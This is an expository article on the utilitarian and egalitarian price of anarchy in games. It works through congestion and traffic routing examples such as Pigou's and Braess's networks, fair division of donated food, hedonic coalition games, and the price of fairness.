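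If players have different routes, the egalitarian price has no bound independent of $N$. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias adapt the network of stages to have $k^p$ stages, each with $k - 1$ local players and long paths of $k^p$ links. A short link with $k$ users has the same delay as a long path, $k^p$, so the local players again have no reason to leave the short links. The long-distance player's delay is $k^{2p}$ instead of $k^p$, so the price is $k^p$, which is on the order of $N^{p/(p+1)}$.

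| Degree $p$ | Worst-case utilitarian price | Growth of egalitarian price | Egalitarian price in one network of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | $N^{1/2}$ | 32 (993 players) |
| 2 | 8 to 9.91 | $N^{2/3}$ | 100 (901 players) |
| 3 | 16 to 47.8 | $N^{3/4}$ | 216 (1,081 players) |

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give only the trivial upper bound, of the order of $N$, and Hao and Michini's survey lists the same gap. It closes if we replace Cauchy–Schwarz with Hölder's inequality. Let every link have delay $x^p$ and let $K$ be the worst-case utilitarian price for degree $p$. Since $(x+1)^p \le 2^p(x^p + 1)$ for whole numbers, the worst-off player's cost is at most $2^p$ times $|t_h| + \sum_{e \in t_h} x_e(s)^p$. Hölder's inequality bounds the second term:

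$$\sum_{e \in t_h} x_e(s)^p \le |t_h|^{\frac{1}{p+1}} \Big(\sum_{e \in t_h} x_e(s)^{p+1}\Big)^{\frac{p}{p+1}} \le M^{\frac{1}{p+1}} (K N M)^{\frac{p}{p+1}} = (KN)^{\frac{p}{p+1}}\,M.$$

The egalitarian price is therefore at most $2^p\big(1 + (KN)^{p/(p+1)}\big)$, which grows at the same rate as the price in the example. For a polynomial with several terms, the argument applies to each term separately.

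### Players with different amounts of traffic

Awerbuch and colleagues also let player $j$ send an amount of traffic $w_j$, so the delay on a link depends on the total traffic on it. Their social cost is the sum of each player's delay multiplied by its traffic, which is how the sum of squared loads weights delays for jobs on machines. For linear delays, the worst-case price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$, about 2.618.

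The proof multiplies each player's equilibrium condition by $w_j$, adds up and applies Cauchy–Schwarz. If $C$ is the social cost at the equilibrium and $C^*$ is the lowest possible, the result is

$$C \le \sqrt{C\,C^*} + C^*.$$

Dividing by $C^*$ and writing $r = \sqrt{C/C^*}$ gives $r^2 \le r + 1$. So $r$ is at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the price of anarchy is at most its square. The same proof works for mixed equilibria.

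The four-player triangle reaches this bound if the two players who had cost 3 each have 1.618 units of traffic and the others each have one. Every player's delay at the bad equilibrium is then 2.618 times its delay at the optimum, so the maximum delay also rises by a factor of 2.618, compared with 3 when all players have equal traffic.

*Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting* (2025) gives a new proof of this bound that also covers players whose traffic counts differently on each link. For two players who travel between the same two points, *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) shows that the worst-case ratio of the unweighted total cost is 2 when their traffic can differ, compared with 1.6 when it is equal. The ratio approaches 2 as one player's traffic becomes much larger than the other's.

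When players have unequal traffic and delays are not linear, there may be no pure equilibrium for these bounds to apply to. Roughgarden gives an example with six links, linear and quadratic delays, and two players with 1 and 2 units of traffic, where at least one player always wants to change routes. A mixed equilibrium still exists, and Awerbuch and colleagues prove that for polynomial delays of degree $p$, the price of anarchy for mixed equilibria is at most of the order of $2^p p^{p+1}$.

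## What happens in traffic with very many drivers?

On a busy road, adding or removing one driver has no noticeable effect on the delay. The standard model of road traffic, which goes back to John Wardrop in 1952, therefore treats traffic as a continuous flow in which each driver is a negligible share. Drivers choosing between two routes compare the current delays and ignore the delay they would add by switching. For linear delays, this lowers the worst-case utilitarian price of anarchy from 5/2 to 4/3.

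A flow is at equilibrium if every route in use has the lowest delay among all routes with the same origin and destination. An equilibrium exists whenever delays are continuous and never fall as traffic rises. All equilibria of a network have the same delay on every link, so they have the same social cost on either measure. Total traffic in the examples is 1 unless stated otherwise, so the total cost equals the average delay.

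### Pigou's and Braess's networks

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Two roads lead from the same origin to the same destination. One always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes $x$ when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium everybody takes it, and everybody's delay is 1. If half the drivers took each road, half would have a delay of 1 and half a delay of 1/2, for an average of 3/4. No split has a lower average, so the utilitarian price of anarchy is 4/3.

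The egalitarian price of anarchy in the same network is 1, because the highest delay is 1 however the drivers divide. Anyone on the constant road has a delay of 1, and if nobody uses that road, all drivers on the other road have a delay of 1.

In the network that Dietrich Braess published in 1968, drivers travel from $s$ to $t$ through either $v$ or $w$. The roads $s \to v$ and $w \to t$ take time $x$ when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use them, and the roads $v \to t$ and $s \to w$ always take 1. Half the drivers go each way, and everybody's delay is $1/2 + 1 = 3/2$. Suppose a new road from $v$ to $w$ takes no time. The route $s \to v \to w \to t$ is never slower than the other two, so everybody takes it, and everybody's delay rises to $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. The optimum is still 3/2 for both average and maximum delay, so both prices of anarchy are 4/3.

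Roughgarden and Tardos describe a mechanical version, in which a weight hangs from two springs connected by a taut string. Cutting the string makes the weight rise. Their bound on traffic implies that cutting in such a system can never reduce the distance from the support to the weight below 3/4 of its original value.

### Why selfish driving costs at most a third more in total

The 4/3 bound on the utilitarian price holds for every network with linear delays and any number of origins and destinations. Let $f$ be an equilibrium and $g$ any other flow of the same traffic, with $f_e$ and $g_e$ the traffic on link $e$ and $\ell_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ its delay. Suppose we freeze every delay at its equilibrium value. Each driver in $f$ is already on a fastest route, so rerouting the traffic cannot lower the total:

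$$\sum_e f_e\,\ell_e(f_e) \le \sum_e g_e\,\ell_e(f_e).$$

Roughgarden proves that this inequality characterises equilibria exactly. For linear delays, each term on the right satisfies

$$g_e\,\ell_e(f_e) = g_e\,\ell_e(g_e) + a_e\,g_e(f_e - g_e) \le g_e\,\ell_e(g_e) + \tfrac{1}{4}a_e f_e^2,$$

because two numbers that add up to $f_e$ have a product of at most $f_e^2/4$. Since $a_e f_e^2$ is at most $f_e\,\ell_e(f_e)$, summing over the links gives $C_{\text{sum}}(f) \le C_{\text{sum}}(g) + \frac{1}{4}C_{\text{sum}}(f)$, and hence $C_{\text{sum}}(f) \le \frac{4}{3}C_{\text{sum}}(g)$. Pigou's network attains the bound because the best flow halves the traffic on the variable road.

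This proof does not depend on the shape of the network. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) shows that the same is true for other delay functions. Under mild conditions, the worst utilitarian price for a class of delays occurs on parallel links between two points, and two links are enough if the class includes constant delays. For polynomials of degree $p$ with nonnegative coefficients, the worst case is Pigou's network with $x^p$ in place of $x$. The price is 1.626 for quadratic delays and 1.896 for cubic ones, and it grows like $p/\ln p$, compared with roughly $p^p$ for finitely many players. Transport engineers often use delays of degree 4, and *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a price of about 2.15 for these.

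### One origin and one destination

If all drivers share an origin and a destination, they all have the same delay at equilibrium. The egalitarian price is then at most the utilitarian price, as Weitz observed in 2001, so it is at most 4/3 for linear delays. For the same reason, an equilibrium with the lowest possible total delay also has the lowest possible maximum delay. An equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay if, for example, every link's delay is a multiple of the same power of its traffic.

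In *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses compare the equilibrium with flows that a planner might choose. For linear delays, the first two columns below give the worst-case ratio to the lowest possible value. The last column gives the ratio of the longest to the shortest delay among routes in use.

| Flow | Maximum cost | Total cost | Longest delay ÷ shortest delay |
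|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Lowest total cost | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest maximum cost | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |

The 1 in the bottom right corner is a best case, because at least one flow with the lowest maximum cost gives all drivers equal delays, but others may not.

Minimizing total cost can leave some drivers with longer delays than others, because the total includes the delay that drivers cause to others. On a link with delay $ax + b$, a little extra traffic adds $2ax + b$ per unit to the total, of which $ax + b$ is its own delay and $ax$ is the extra delay for drivers already there. When the total is lowest, these added delays are equal along all routes in use, since otherwise moving some drivers would lower the total. The added delay on a link is between one and two times the delay itself, so the delays on these routes differ by at most a factor of 2. For polynomial delays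 of degree $p$, the bound is $p+1$.

In two versions of Pigou's network, the longest delay is twice the shortest when the total is lowest, but only in the first are some drivers worse off than at equilibrium. Suppose the constant road takes 1.9 instead of 1. At equilibrium, everybody takes the variable road and has a delay of 1. The total is lowest when 5% of drivers take the constant road and the others have a delay of 0.95. The average falls only to 0.9975, while the delay of those 5% rises to 1.9. Now suppose the constant road takes 0.1. At equilibrium, everybody has a delay of 0.1. The total is lowest when 5% of drivers take the variable road and have a delay of 0.05, while the others still have a delay of 0.1.

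| Constant road takes | Longest ÷ shortest delay | Longest ÷ equilibrium delay | Average ÷ shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.95 |

Su and colleagues prove that all three ratios have the same worst case over a class of delay functions, even though the ratios can differ on a particular network. They also point out that the theorem about unequal delays in *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* omits a condition it needs. The traffic on a link times its delay must be a convex function of the traffic, meaning that the function's slope never decreases as traffic grows.

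A planner who wants a low total delay without too much inequality can limit the ratio of the average delay to the shortest, or the ratio of the longest delay to the shortest. Su and colleagues show that a limit on the first ratio never leads to a higher total than the same limit on the second. They computed approximate solutions for the road networks of Anaheim, Sioux Falls, Massachusetts and Friedrichshain. Limiting the first ratio gave a strictly lower total at every data point except one in Friedrichshain.

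### When the two optima differ

With quadratic delays, the flow with the lowest maximum delay may have to give some drivers longer delays than others. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses give an example with two identical stages in a row. In each stage, drivers choose between a fast road with delay $x^2$ and a slow road with delay $\frac{3}{2}x^2 + 1$.

| Flow | Share on the fast road in each stage | Maximum cost | Average cost |
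|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest total cost | 69% | 1.620 to 2.287 | 1.366 |
| Lowest maximum cost | 60% | 1.6 | 1.424 |

The utilitarian price of anarchy is $2/1.366 \approx 1.46$ and the egalitarian price of anarchy is $2/1.6 = 1.25$. In the flow with the lowest maximum delay, 40% of the drivers take the slow road only in the first stage, 40% take it only in the second, and 20% never take it. The drivers who never take it have a delay of 0.72, and the others have a delay of 1.6.

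The second row has a range because the traffic on each road determines the average cost but not the maximum. The longest delay is 1.620 if no driver takes the slow road in both stages and 2.287 if some drivers do. The average is 1.366 in both cases.

The lowest maximum delay is hard to compute because it depends on who takes which combination of roads. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses prove that the problem is NP-hard, even with linear delays and a single origin and destination. Suppose drivers pass through a row of stages with sizes $q_1, \dots, q_k$, and in stage $i$ they choose between a road with delay $q_i x$ and a road that always takes $q_i$. The lowest average delay is 3/4 of the sum of the sizes, and it is reached only when half the traffic takes each road. The maximum can be this low only if every driver has exactly the average delay.

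With stages of sizes 3, 2 and 1, the lowest average delay is 4.5. A driver saves half of a stage's size by taking the variable road there, so a driver with a delay of 4.5 takes the variable road in stages whose sizes add up to 3. Every driver can have this delay if half of them take the variable road in the stage of size 3 and the other half take it in the stages of sizes 2 and 1. With sizes 3, 2 and 2, each driver would need stages whose sizes add up to 3.5, and no combination does. Deciding whether the maximum delay can be as low as the lowest average therefore amounts to deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two parts with equal sums, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every list.

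Even a planner who already knows how much traffic each road should carry faces the same difficulty when assigning drivers to routes. An equilibrium is much easier to compute, and when delays are linear, its maximum delay is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible maximum.

All of these results treat traffic as steady. When traffic moves through a network over time, the social cost can be the time when the last of it arrives. *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) shows that the price of anarchy can then be at least $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, even if the network is a row of junctions. Earlier work had proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds this value if a monotonicity conjecture is true. The conjecture is that, for a fixed amount of traffic on a fixed network, the equilibrium arrival time of the last traffic changes in only one direction as the traffic enters at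 a faster rate.

### Several origins

With several origins, drivers who start in different places can have different delays at equilibrium, and the egalitarian price of anarchy is unbounded. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses show this with linear delays and a single destination. In a version with ten origins, junctions are numbered from 10 down to 0, and everybody drives to junction 0. Junction 1 sends out 0.01 units of traffic, and each higher-numbered junction sends out 1% as much as the one numbered just below it. Two roads lead from each junction to the next. The wide road always takes 1 unit of time. The narrow road's delay is proportional to its traffic and reaches 1 when the road carries as much traffic as starts at that junction.

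At equilibrium, the drivers who start at a junction fill its narrow road, and those from farther away take the wide one. Every stage takes 1, so drivers from junction 10 have a delay of 10. Suppose instead that all drivers take the wide road out of their own junction and narrow roads after that. Each narrow road then carries only traffic from farther away, about 1% of what would fill it, and takes about 0.01. Drivers from junction 10 now have the highest delay in the network, about 1.09, so the egalitarian price is at least 9.2.

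The utilitarian price is only 1.33. Each stage is close to a copy of Pigou's network, and the total is lowest when about half the traffic in each stage uses each road. So few drivers come from junction 10 that their delay hardly affects the total. With more junctions and a steeper fall in traffic, the egalitarian price grows in proportion to the number of junctions, while the utilitarian price stays below 4/3.

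If roads have strict capacities, the egalitarian price of anarchy can be unbounded even when all drivers start from a single origin. We can add one common origin with a road to each junction that takes no time to travel, and set the capacity of each new road to exactly the traffic that used to start at that junction. Every driver now has the same origin and destination, but the full roads force the traffic to divide as before.

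### When delays can be arbitrarily steep

If the delay functions can have any shape, the utilitarian price can grow without bound while the egalitarian price stays at 1. In Pigou's network with delay $x^{100}$ on the variable road, all drivers take that road at equilibrium and have a delay of 1. Sending 4.5% of them along the constant road would cut the delay for the rest to 0.01 and the average to 0.055, so the utilitarian price is about 18. The egalitarian price is 1 because the diverted drivers would still have a delay of 1. Roughgarden and Tardos prove that, even with steep delays, the total cost at equilibrium is at most the lowest total cost of routing twice as much traffic.

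Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues (2011) prove in *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing* that, with one origin and one destination, the worst egalitarian price of anarchy is exactly $n - 1$ in networks with $n$ junctions, counting the origin and the destination. The bound holds for all continuous delays that never fall as traffic rises.

A network of four junctions in a row reaches a price of anarchy of 3. Two roads join each pair of neighbouring junctions. One always takes time 1, and the other takes no time if it carries at most two thirds of the traffic but takes time 1 if it carries all of it. At equilibrium everybody uses the variable roads and has a delay of 3. If the drivers instead form three equal groups, and each group takes the constant road between a different pair of neighbouring junctions, every variable road carries two thirds of the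 traffic and everybody's delay is 1.

For the upper bound, let $D$ be the delay that all drivers have at equilibrium, and let $d(v)$ be the shortest time from the origin to junction $v$ under the equilibrium delays. Lin and colleagues show that we can list the junctions in order of $d(v)$ so that equilibrium traffic only moves forward in the list. The list has at most $n-1$ steps from the origin, where $d = 0$, to the destination, where $d = D$, so at least one step raises $d$ by $D/(n-1)$ or more.

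Suppose we split the junctions into two groups at that jump. At equilibrium, no traffic crosses the split backward, so the links that cross it forward together carry exactly all the traffic. In any other flow, these links carry at least as much in total, so at least one of them is in use and carries no less than it did at equilibrium. Its delay is therefore no lower than at equilibrium. The equilibrium delay was at least $D/(n-1)$, because otherwise there would be a quicker way across the jump. So in every flow, some driver has a delay of at least $D/(n-1)$.

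The proof shows that at least one driver uses a slow link, but very few drivers may do so, so the proof doesn't bound the total delay. In Pigou's network with the delay function $x^{100}$, only 4.5% of the drivers need to have a delay of 1.

A bound on the egalitarian price also limits Braess's paradox, because the equilibrium after closing a road is a possible flow in the original network. For networks with one origin and destination, Lin and colleagues prove the sharper result that closing $c$ roads can reduce the equilibrium delay by a factor of at most $c+1$. Closing a single road can therefore at best halve the delay. Braess's network gets arbitrarily close to this limit if we replace the delay function $x$ with a high enough power of $x$.

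### Two groups of drivers and exponential losses

With two origin–destination pairs, the egalitarian price can grow exponentially with the number of junctions. Lin and colleagues construct a family of networks in which each group of drivers has a main route that includes short cuts for the other group. These shared links take no time until their traffic rises slightly above one unit. When one group uses a short cut, it overloads a link on the other group's main route. Some of the drivers there then take short cuts of their own, which overload further links. The delays on the overloaded links are successive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two.

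In the 48-junction network in this family, the equilibrium delays of the two groups are 6,766 and 10,946. Closing one road reduces them to 1 and 0. The egalitarian price is therefore at least 10,946, compared with at most 47 for a network of the same size with one origin and destination. Lin and colleagues also prove that for a fixed number of origin-destination pairs, the price grows at most exponentially in the number of junctions. For total cost, the worst-case price does not depend on the number of pairs.

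### Judging traffic by its most congested link

Operators of communication networks often care less about travel times than about the delay on their busiest link, because a link with spare capacity can take over traffic when another fails. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses show that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad by this measure, even if it has the lowest total cost and the lowest maximum cost.

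Suppose drivers choose between a single road with delay $x$ and a chain of nine roads, each with delay $x/9$, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers using the road. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each route and everybody's delay is 1/2, which minimizes both the total delay and the maximum delay of any driver. If social cost is instead the delay on the slowest link, the equilibrium cost is still 1/2, because the single road is the slowest link. If 90% of the drivers used the chain, every link would have a delay of only 0.1. The equilibrium is therefore five times worse than the optimum on this measure, and the ratio grows without limit as the chain gets longer.

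The opposite conflict occurs if each road in the chain has delay $x$. The equilibrium sends 90% of the drivers along the single road, and everybody's delay is 0.9. The delay on the slowest link is lowest when half the drivers use the chain. That delay is then 0.5, but the drivers on the chain have a total delay of 4.5.

Cole and colleagues change the game so that each driver cares only about the slowest link on its route. Suppose 10 units of traffic can use ten parallel routes, each with a middle link whose delay equals its traffic $x$ and no other delays. Links with no delay lead from the end of each middle link to the start of the next. If everybody drives through all ten middle links, each link carries all the traffic and takes 10. A driver who used only one of them would still have a slowest link of 10, so this is an equilibrium. If the traffic spread out evenly, everybody's slowest link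 would take 1. Both prices of anarchy are therefore at least 10, although delays are linear and all drivers have the same origin and destination. Drivers who cared about their whole travel time would never take the detour, because it would last 100 instead of the 10 needed for a single middle link.

The detour is possible because drivers have no reason to avoid a slow link once another link on their route is just as slow. Cole and colleagues rule it out by also requiring drivers to reach every junction on their route at the lowest possible cost. Common routing protocols satisfy this condition because they compute the best route to every junction. The utilitarian price is then again at most 4/3 for linear delays with one origin and destination. Since all drivers have equal costs at such an equilibrium, the same bound holds for the egalitarian price.

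With two groups of drivers, avoiding detours is not enough. Suppose there are 90 parallel routes instead of ten, and 90 units of traffic spread evenly over them. A second group of 9 units must choose between a path through all 90 middle links and a direct road that always costs 10. If the second group uses the middle links, each link carries 10 units, so every driver's cost is 10 and nobody gains by switching. The total cost is 990. If the second group took the direct road, its drivers would still have a cost of 10, but the cost for each driver in the first group would fall to 1, and the total would be 180. The equilibrium therefore has 5.5 times the total cost of the alternative. Yet no flow has a lower maximum cost, because anyone in the second group who takes the direct road has a cost of 10, and if the whole group uses the middle links, those links carry at least 10 units on average.

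## What changes when players seek payoffs instead of avoiding costs?

In many games, players seek payoffs such as food, profit or good company. In these games, either the utilitarian or the egalitarian price of anarchy can be 1 while the other is infinite, even with only two players. When $n$ players minimize costs instead, neither price can be more than $n$ times the other.

Let $v_i(s) \ge 0$ be player $i$'s payoff in outcome $s$. Equilibria are defined as for costs, except that each player now wants a high payoff. The egalitarian measure is now the smallest payoff, because the worst-off player is the one who gets least. The optimum moves to the top of the fraction, so that a higher price still means a greater loss:

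$$\text{utilitarian price} = \frac{\max_{s \in S} \sum_i v_i(s)}{\min_{s \in E} \sum_i v_i(s)}, \qquad \text{egalitarian price} = \frac{\max_{s \in S} \min_i v_i(s)}{\min_{s \in E} \min_i v_i(s)}.$$

As with costs, the price is infinite if only the bottom is zero, and 1 if both are.

These ratios make no sense for negative payoffs. A total of −1 at the optimum and −2 at the equilibrium would give a price of 1/2, as if the equilibrium were better. In *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents*, each payoff is the negative of a sum of penalties, so the paper reverses the sign and defines both prices in terms of costs. It also leaves out players who like to disagree with others, because their costs could be negative.

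### Why the factor-n limit disappears

The limit for costs relies on the total cost being at most $n$ times the largest cost. The total payoff is at least $n$ times the smallest payoff, but the smallest payoff puts no upper limit on it.

Suppose player 1 can keep a prize or share it equally with player 2, who has no choice to make. Keeping it gives payoffs of (1, 0) and sharing it gives (½, ½), so the only equilibrium is for player 1 to keep it. The total payoff is 1 either way, so the utilitarian price is 1. The smallest payoff is 0 at the equilibrium but would be ½ if player 1 shared, so the egalitarian price is infinite. If we gave each player a cost of 1 minus their payoff, the costs would be (0, 1) and (½, ½), and the egalitarian price would be only 2.

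In a second game, player 2 chooses whether to help player 1 and gets 1 in either case. The payoffs are $(M, 1)$ with help and $(1, 1)$ without. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the utilitarian price is $(M+1)/2$, which grows without limit as $M$ grows. The smallest payoff is 1 in both outcomes, so the egalitarian price is 1. The utilitarian price is unbounded even without the tie. If player 2 got 1.01 for not helping, not helping would be the only equilibrium, and the utilitarian price would be $(M+1)/2.01$.

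The gap between the prices again depends on inequality. Let $q(s)$ be the average payoff divided by the smallest payoff, and suppose all payoffs are positive. Let $e$ be the equilibrium with the lowest smallest payoff and $m$ the outcome with the highest. If we write each smallest payoff as the average divided by $q$, we get

$$\text{egalitarian price} = \frac{q(e)}{q(m)} \cdot \frac{\sum_i v_i(m)}{\sum_i v_i(e)} \le \frac{q(e)}{q(m)} \cdot \text{utilitarian price}.$$

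For costs, the corresponding measure of inequality never exceeds $n$, but $q$ has no upper limit in general. It does have one if every player always gets at least a fixed share of the average payoff. For example, if that share is a tenth, neither price can be more than ten times the other.

Both prices can also be infinite in the same game. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets nothing.

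In cost games, too, both prices can grow without limit, as in the two-place example from *Nonatomic Non-Cooperative Neighbourhood Balancing Games*. The same paper proves that the best equilibrium is optimal on both measures if costs are linear and any two places affect each other equally.

### Sharing out donated food

A food bank receives donations throughout the day and has to pass each item on before it knows what will arrive next. Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Online Fair Division* while working with Food Bank Australia. In their model, $k$ charities each have a private value for every item, and when an item arrives, each charity says whether it likes it. The LIKE mechanism gives the item to one of the charities that said yes, chosen uniformly at random. BALANCED LIKE chooses in the same way, but only among the charities that said yes and have received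 the fewest items so far.

A charity's strategy is its list of answers, and its payoff is the expected value of what it receives. The egalitarian measure is the smallest of these payoffs. The model assumes that every charity knows which items will arrive and what the others want. Real charities rarely know this.

A charity loses nothing by saying yes to an item it doesn't value, and this allows some odd equilibria. Suppose three charities each want a different one of three items, but all say yes to everything. Each gets the item it wants only a third of the time, and no charity can improve its own chances by answering differently. Aleksandrov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that saying yes has a tiny cost. Under LIKE, the only remaining equilibrium is then the one in which each charity says yes to exactly the items it values, because an answer affects only who gets that one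 item.

For this equilibrium, the worst-case price of LIKE is $k$ on both measures. Let $V_i$ be the total value of all items to charity $i$, which is the most any allocation can give it. At most $k$ charities compete for each item, so charity $i$ expects at least $V_i/k$. The total and the smallest payoff are therefore also at least $1/k$ of their best possible values.

Two examples with three charities show that both bounds are tight.

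| Items and values | Payoffs at equilibrium | Best payoffs | Utilitarian price | Egalitarian price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine items; charity 1 values the first three at 1 each, the others value all nine at 1 each | (1, 4, 4) | (3, 3, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Three items; each charity values a different one at 0.98 and the other two at 0.01 each | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.98, 0.98, 0.98) | 2.94 | 2.94 |

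With $k$ charities and $k^2$ items, the first example has an egalitarian price of exactly $k$. Its utilitarian price is 1, as in any game where each charity values each item at 0 or 1, because every item then goes to a charity that values it at 1. In the second example, the utilitarian price approaches $k$ as the small values shrink. It cannot reach $k$, because every charity would have to get everything it values at the optimum while competing with all the others for each of those items, which is impossible.

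Under LIKE, charity 1 in the first example receives nothing about 30% of the time. Under BALANCED LIKE, the first three items always go to three different charities, so charity 1 gets exactly one of them. Its average payoff is still 1, so the egalitarian price is again at least $k$.

Aleksandrov and colleagues give only lower bounds for BALANCED LIKE, but if all values are 0 or 1, the egalitarian price is also less than $2k$. Suppose a charity says yes to the $L$ items it values and receives $a$ of them. It loses an item only to a rival that had received no more items than it had, so it loses to each rival at most $a+1$ times. Therefore $L \le a + (k-1)(a+1)$, so $a$ is at least $L/k$ rounded down, which is more than $L/(2k)$ when $L \ge k$. If $L < k$, the charity has a chance of at least $1/k$ at each item until it wins one, so it also receives more than $L/(2k)$ on average. Every charity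 can answer honestly, so at any equilibrium it gets more than $L/(2k)$ on average.

For general values, Aleksandrov and colleagues state that the utilitarian price of BALANCED LIKE also comes arbitrarily close to $k$. Their proof uses the second example and assumes that honest answers are an equilibrium, but under this mechanism they are not. With two charities, the one whose favourite item comes second can bring about the optimal outcome by declining the first item. The other charity then gets the first item, and the one that declined is certain to get the second because it has received nothing so far.

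The bound is correct, and an example with one item proves it. Suppose one charity values the item at 1 and the others value it at 0.01. They all say yes, so the expected total is only slightly above $1/k$, although a total of 1 is possible.

In computer experiments with up to five charities and ten items, the worst-off charity did better under BALANCED LIKE than under LIKE. With random values of 0 or 1, strategic answers often raised the smallest payoff slightly, even at the worst equilibrium.

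### Choosing whom to join

Players can also gain from being in the same group. In a modified fractional hedonic game, players divide into groups, and each pair has a weight that measures how much both gain from being together. A player's payoff is the average weight between it and the other members of its group, or 0 if it is alone. For example, a politician may want to join the party with the highest share of like-minded members.

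Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj bounded the loss in total payoff in *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018), then studied the smallest payoff in *On the Performance of Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2019). They consider three notions of stability. At a pure equilibrium, no player gains by moving alone to another group. At a strong equilibrium, no set of players can all gain by changing groups together. An outcome is in the core if no set of players would all gain by forming a new group of their own.

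| Stable outcomes | Worst-case utilitarian price | Worst-case egalitarian price |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibria, no negative weights | Grows in proportion to $n$, at most $n-1$ | $n-1$ |
| Strong equilibria, weights 0 or 1 | 2 | Grows in proportion to $n$ |
| Core, weights 0 or 1 | 2 | Unbounded |
| Core, any weights | At most 4 | Unbounded |

The proof of the $n-1$ bound is similar to the one for LIKE. A player can always join its favourite partner's group. That group has at most $n-1$ other members, so the player gets at least $1/(n-1)$ of its highest possible payoff.

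Ten players in a row reach this bound if each gains 1 from being with either neighbour. If all ten are in one group, the two at the ends get 1/9 each and the others get 2/9. Nobody gains by leaving, because a player alone gets nothing. If they split into neighbouring pairs, everybody would get 1. The egalitarian price is therefore 9, and the total payoff in the single group is 2 instead of 10.

Strong equilibria do much better on total payoff. If all weights are 0 or 1, no payoff can exceed 1. If two players could both get 1 by pairing up, one of them may have almost nothing, but the other must already have 1, or they would leave together.

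In a version of the example from Monaco and colleagues, ten insiders all gain from one another's company. Each insider also has one friend outside the circle, and the ten friends share one acquaintance. In one stable outcome, the insiders form one group, and the friends and the acquaintance form another. The insiders and the acquaintance get 1 each, while each friend gets only 1/10. No insider would gain by leaving with a friend. If nine insiders paired up with their friends, and the tenth formed a trio with its friend and the acquaintance, everyone would get at least ½. The smallest payoff would be five times as high, but the total would rise only from 12 to 20.

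The core can leave a player with nothing, as in the game with the prize. Suppose three players are in a row and each gains 1 from being with a neighbour. If the first two form a pair, the payoffs are (1, 1, 0). The third player would like to join, but in the core it needs the others' consent, and they have nothing to gain. If all three were together, the payoffs would be (½, 1, ½). The total is 2 in both cases, so the utilitarian price is 1, but the egalitarian price is infinite because the worst-off player gets 0 instead of ½. If the first two players gain 2 from each other, the pair is the only outcome in the core, so even the best core outcome leaves the third player with nothing.

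### The price of fairness

The price of fairness compares the best outcome overall with the best outcome that satisfies some fairness rule. A planner divides the goods and nobody acts strategically, so no equilibrium is involved. In *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara (2024) measure outcomes by the smallest payoff anyone receives. Each of the $n$ people values the full set of goods at 1.

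One of the rules is that an allocation must be envy-free up to one good, which means that if one person envies another's bundle, removing a single good from that bundle ends the envy. The egalitarian price of fairness for this rule is between $n-1$ and $2n-1$, while the utilitarian price is only of order $\sqrt{n}$. The egalitarian price grows faster, even though one might expect the rule to do little harm when the aim is to help the worst-off person.

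Celine and colleagues prove the lower bound with an example like this one. Four people share one large good and 100 small ones. The first person values only the large good. The other three also value it most, but the second and third get a tiny value from each small good, and the fourth gets a far smaller one. To maximize the smallest payoff, the planner gives the first person the large good, the second and third one small good each, and the fourth the other 98. The second and third then envy the fourth. Under the rule, these three must share the small goods almost equally, so the fourth gets at most 34. The smallest payoff falls by a factor of about 2.9, which approaches 3 as the number of small goods grows. If everybody must receive the same number of goods, give or take one, the worst-case price is exactly $n$.

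The same ratio can measure the loss from choosing the allocation with the highest total payoff. Suppose two people value three goods at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The total is highest if the first person gets the first two goods and the second person gets the third, for payoffs of 1 and 0.02. If each person instead gets one of the first two goods and the second person also gets the third, the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.51. The total falls from 1.02 to 1.01, but the smallest payoff is 25 times as high, and this factor grows without limit as the two people's values become more alike. With two people, choosing the allocation with the highest product of payoffs, known as the Nash welfare, never lowers the smallest payoff by more than a factor of 2 from its highest possible value, but with three or more people this loss is also unbounded.

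## Do the prices depend on the units of cost?

Adding the same constant to every cost, or measuring one player's costs in different units, gives no player a reason to act differently, but it can change both prices of anarchy. The fairness ratios just described depend on such a choice, because Celine and colleagues set each person's value for the full set of goods at exactly 1.

### Adding a constant to every cost

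Suppose we add a constant $c$ to every player's cost in every outcome. Both sides of the equilibrium condition rise by $c$, so the equilibria stay the same. Every total rises by $nc$ and every maximum by $c$, so the optima stay the same too. The ratios do not. If the totals at the worst equilibrium and the optimum were $a$ and $b$, and the maxima were $A$ and $B$, the prices become

$$\frac{a + nc}{b + nc} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{A + c}{B + c}.$$

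*Invariant Price of Anarchy* gives the example of an access road that everybody must drive before reaching a fork. If the fork is Pigou's network and the access road takes 1 unit of time, the average delay is 2 at equilibrium and 1.75 at the optimum. The access road lowers the utilitarian price from 4/3 to 8/7, although selfish driving still adds a quarter of a unit to the average delay.

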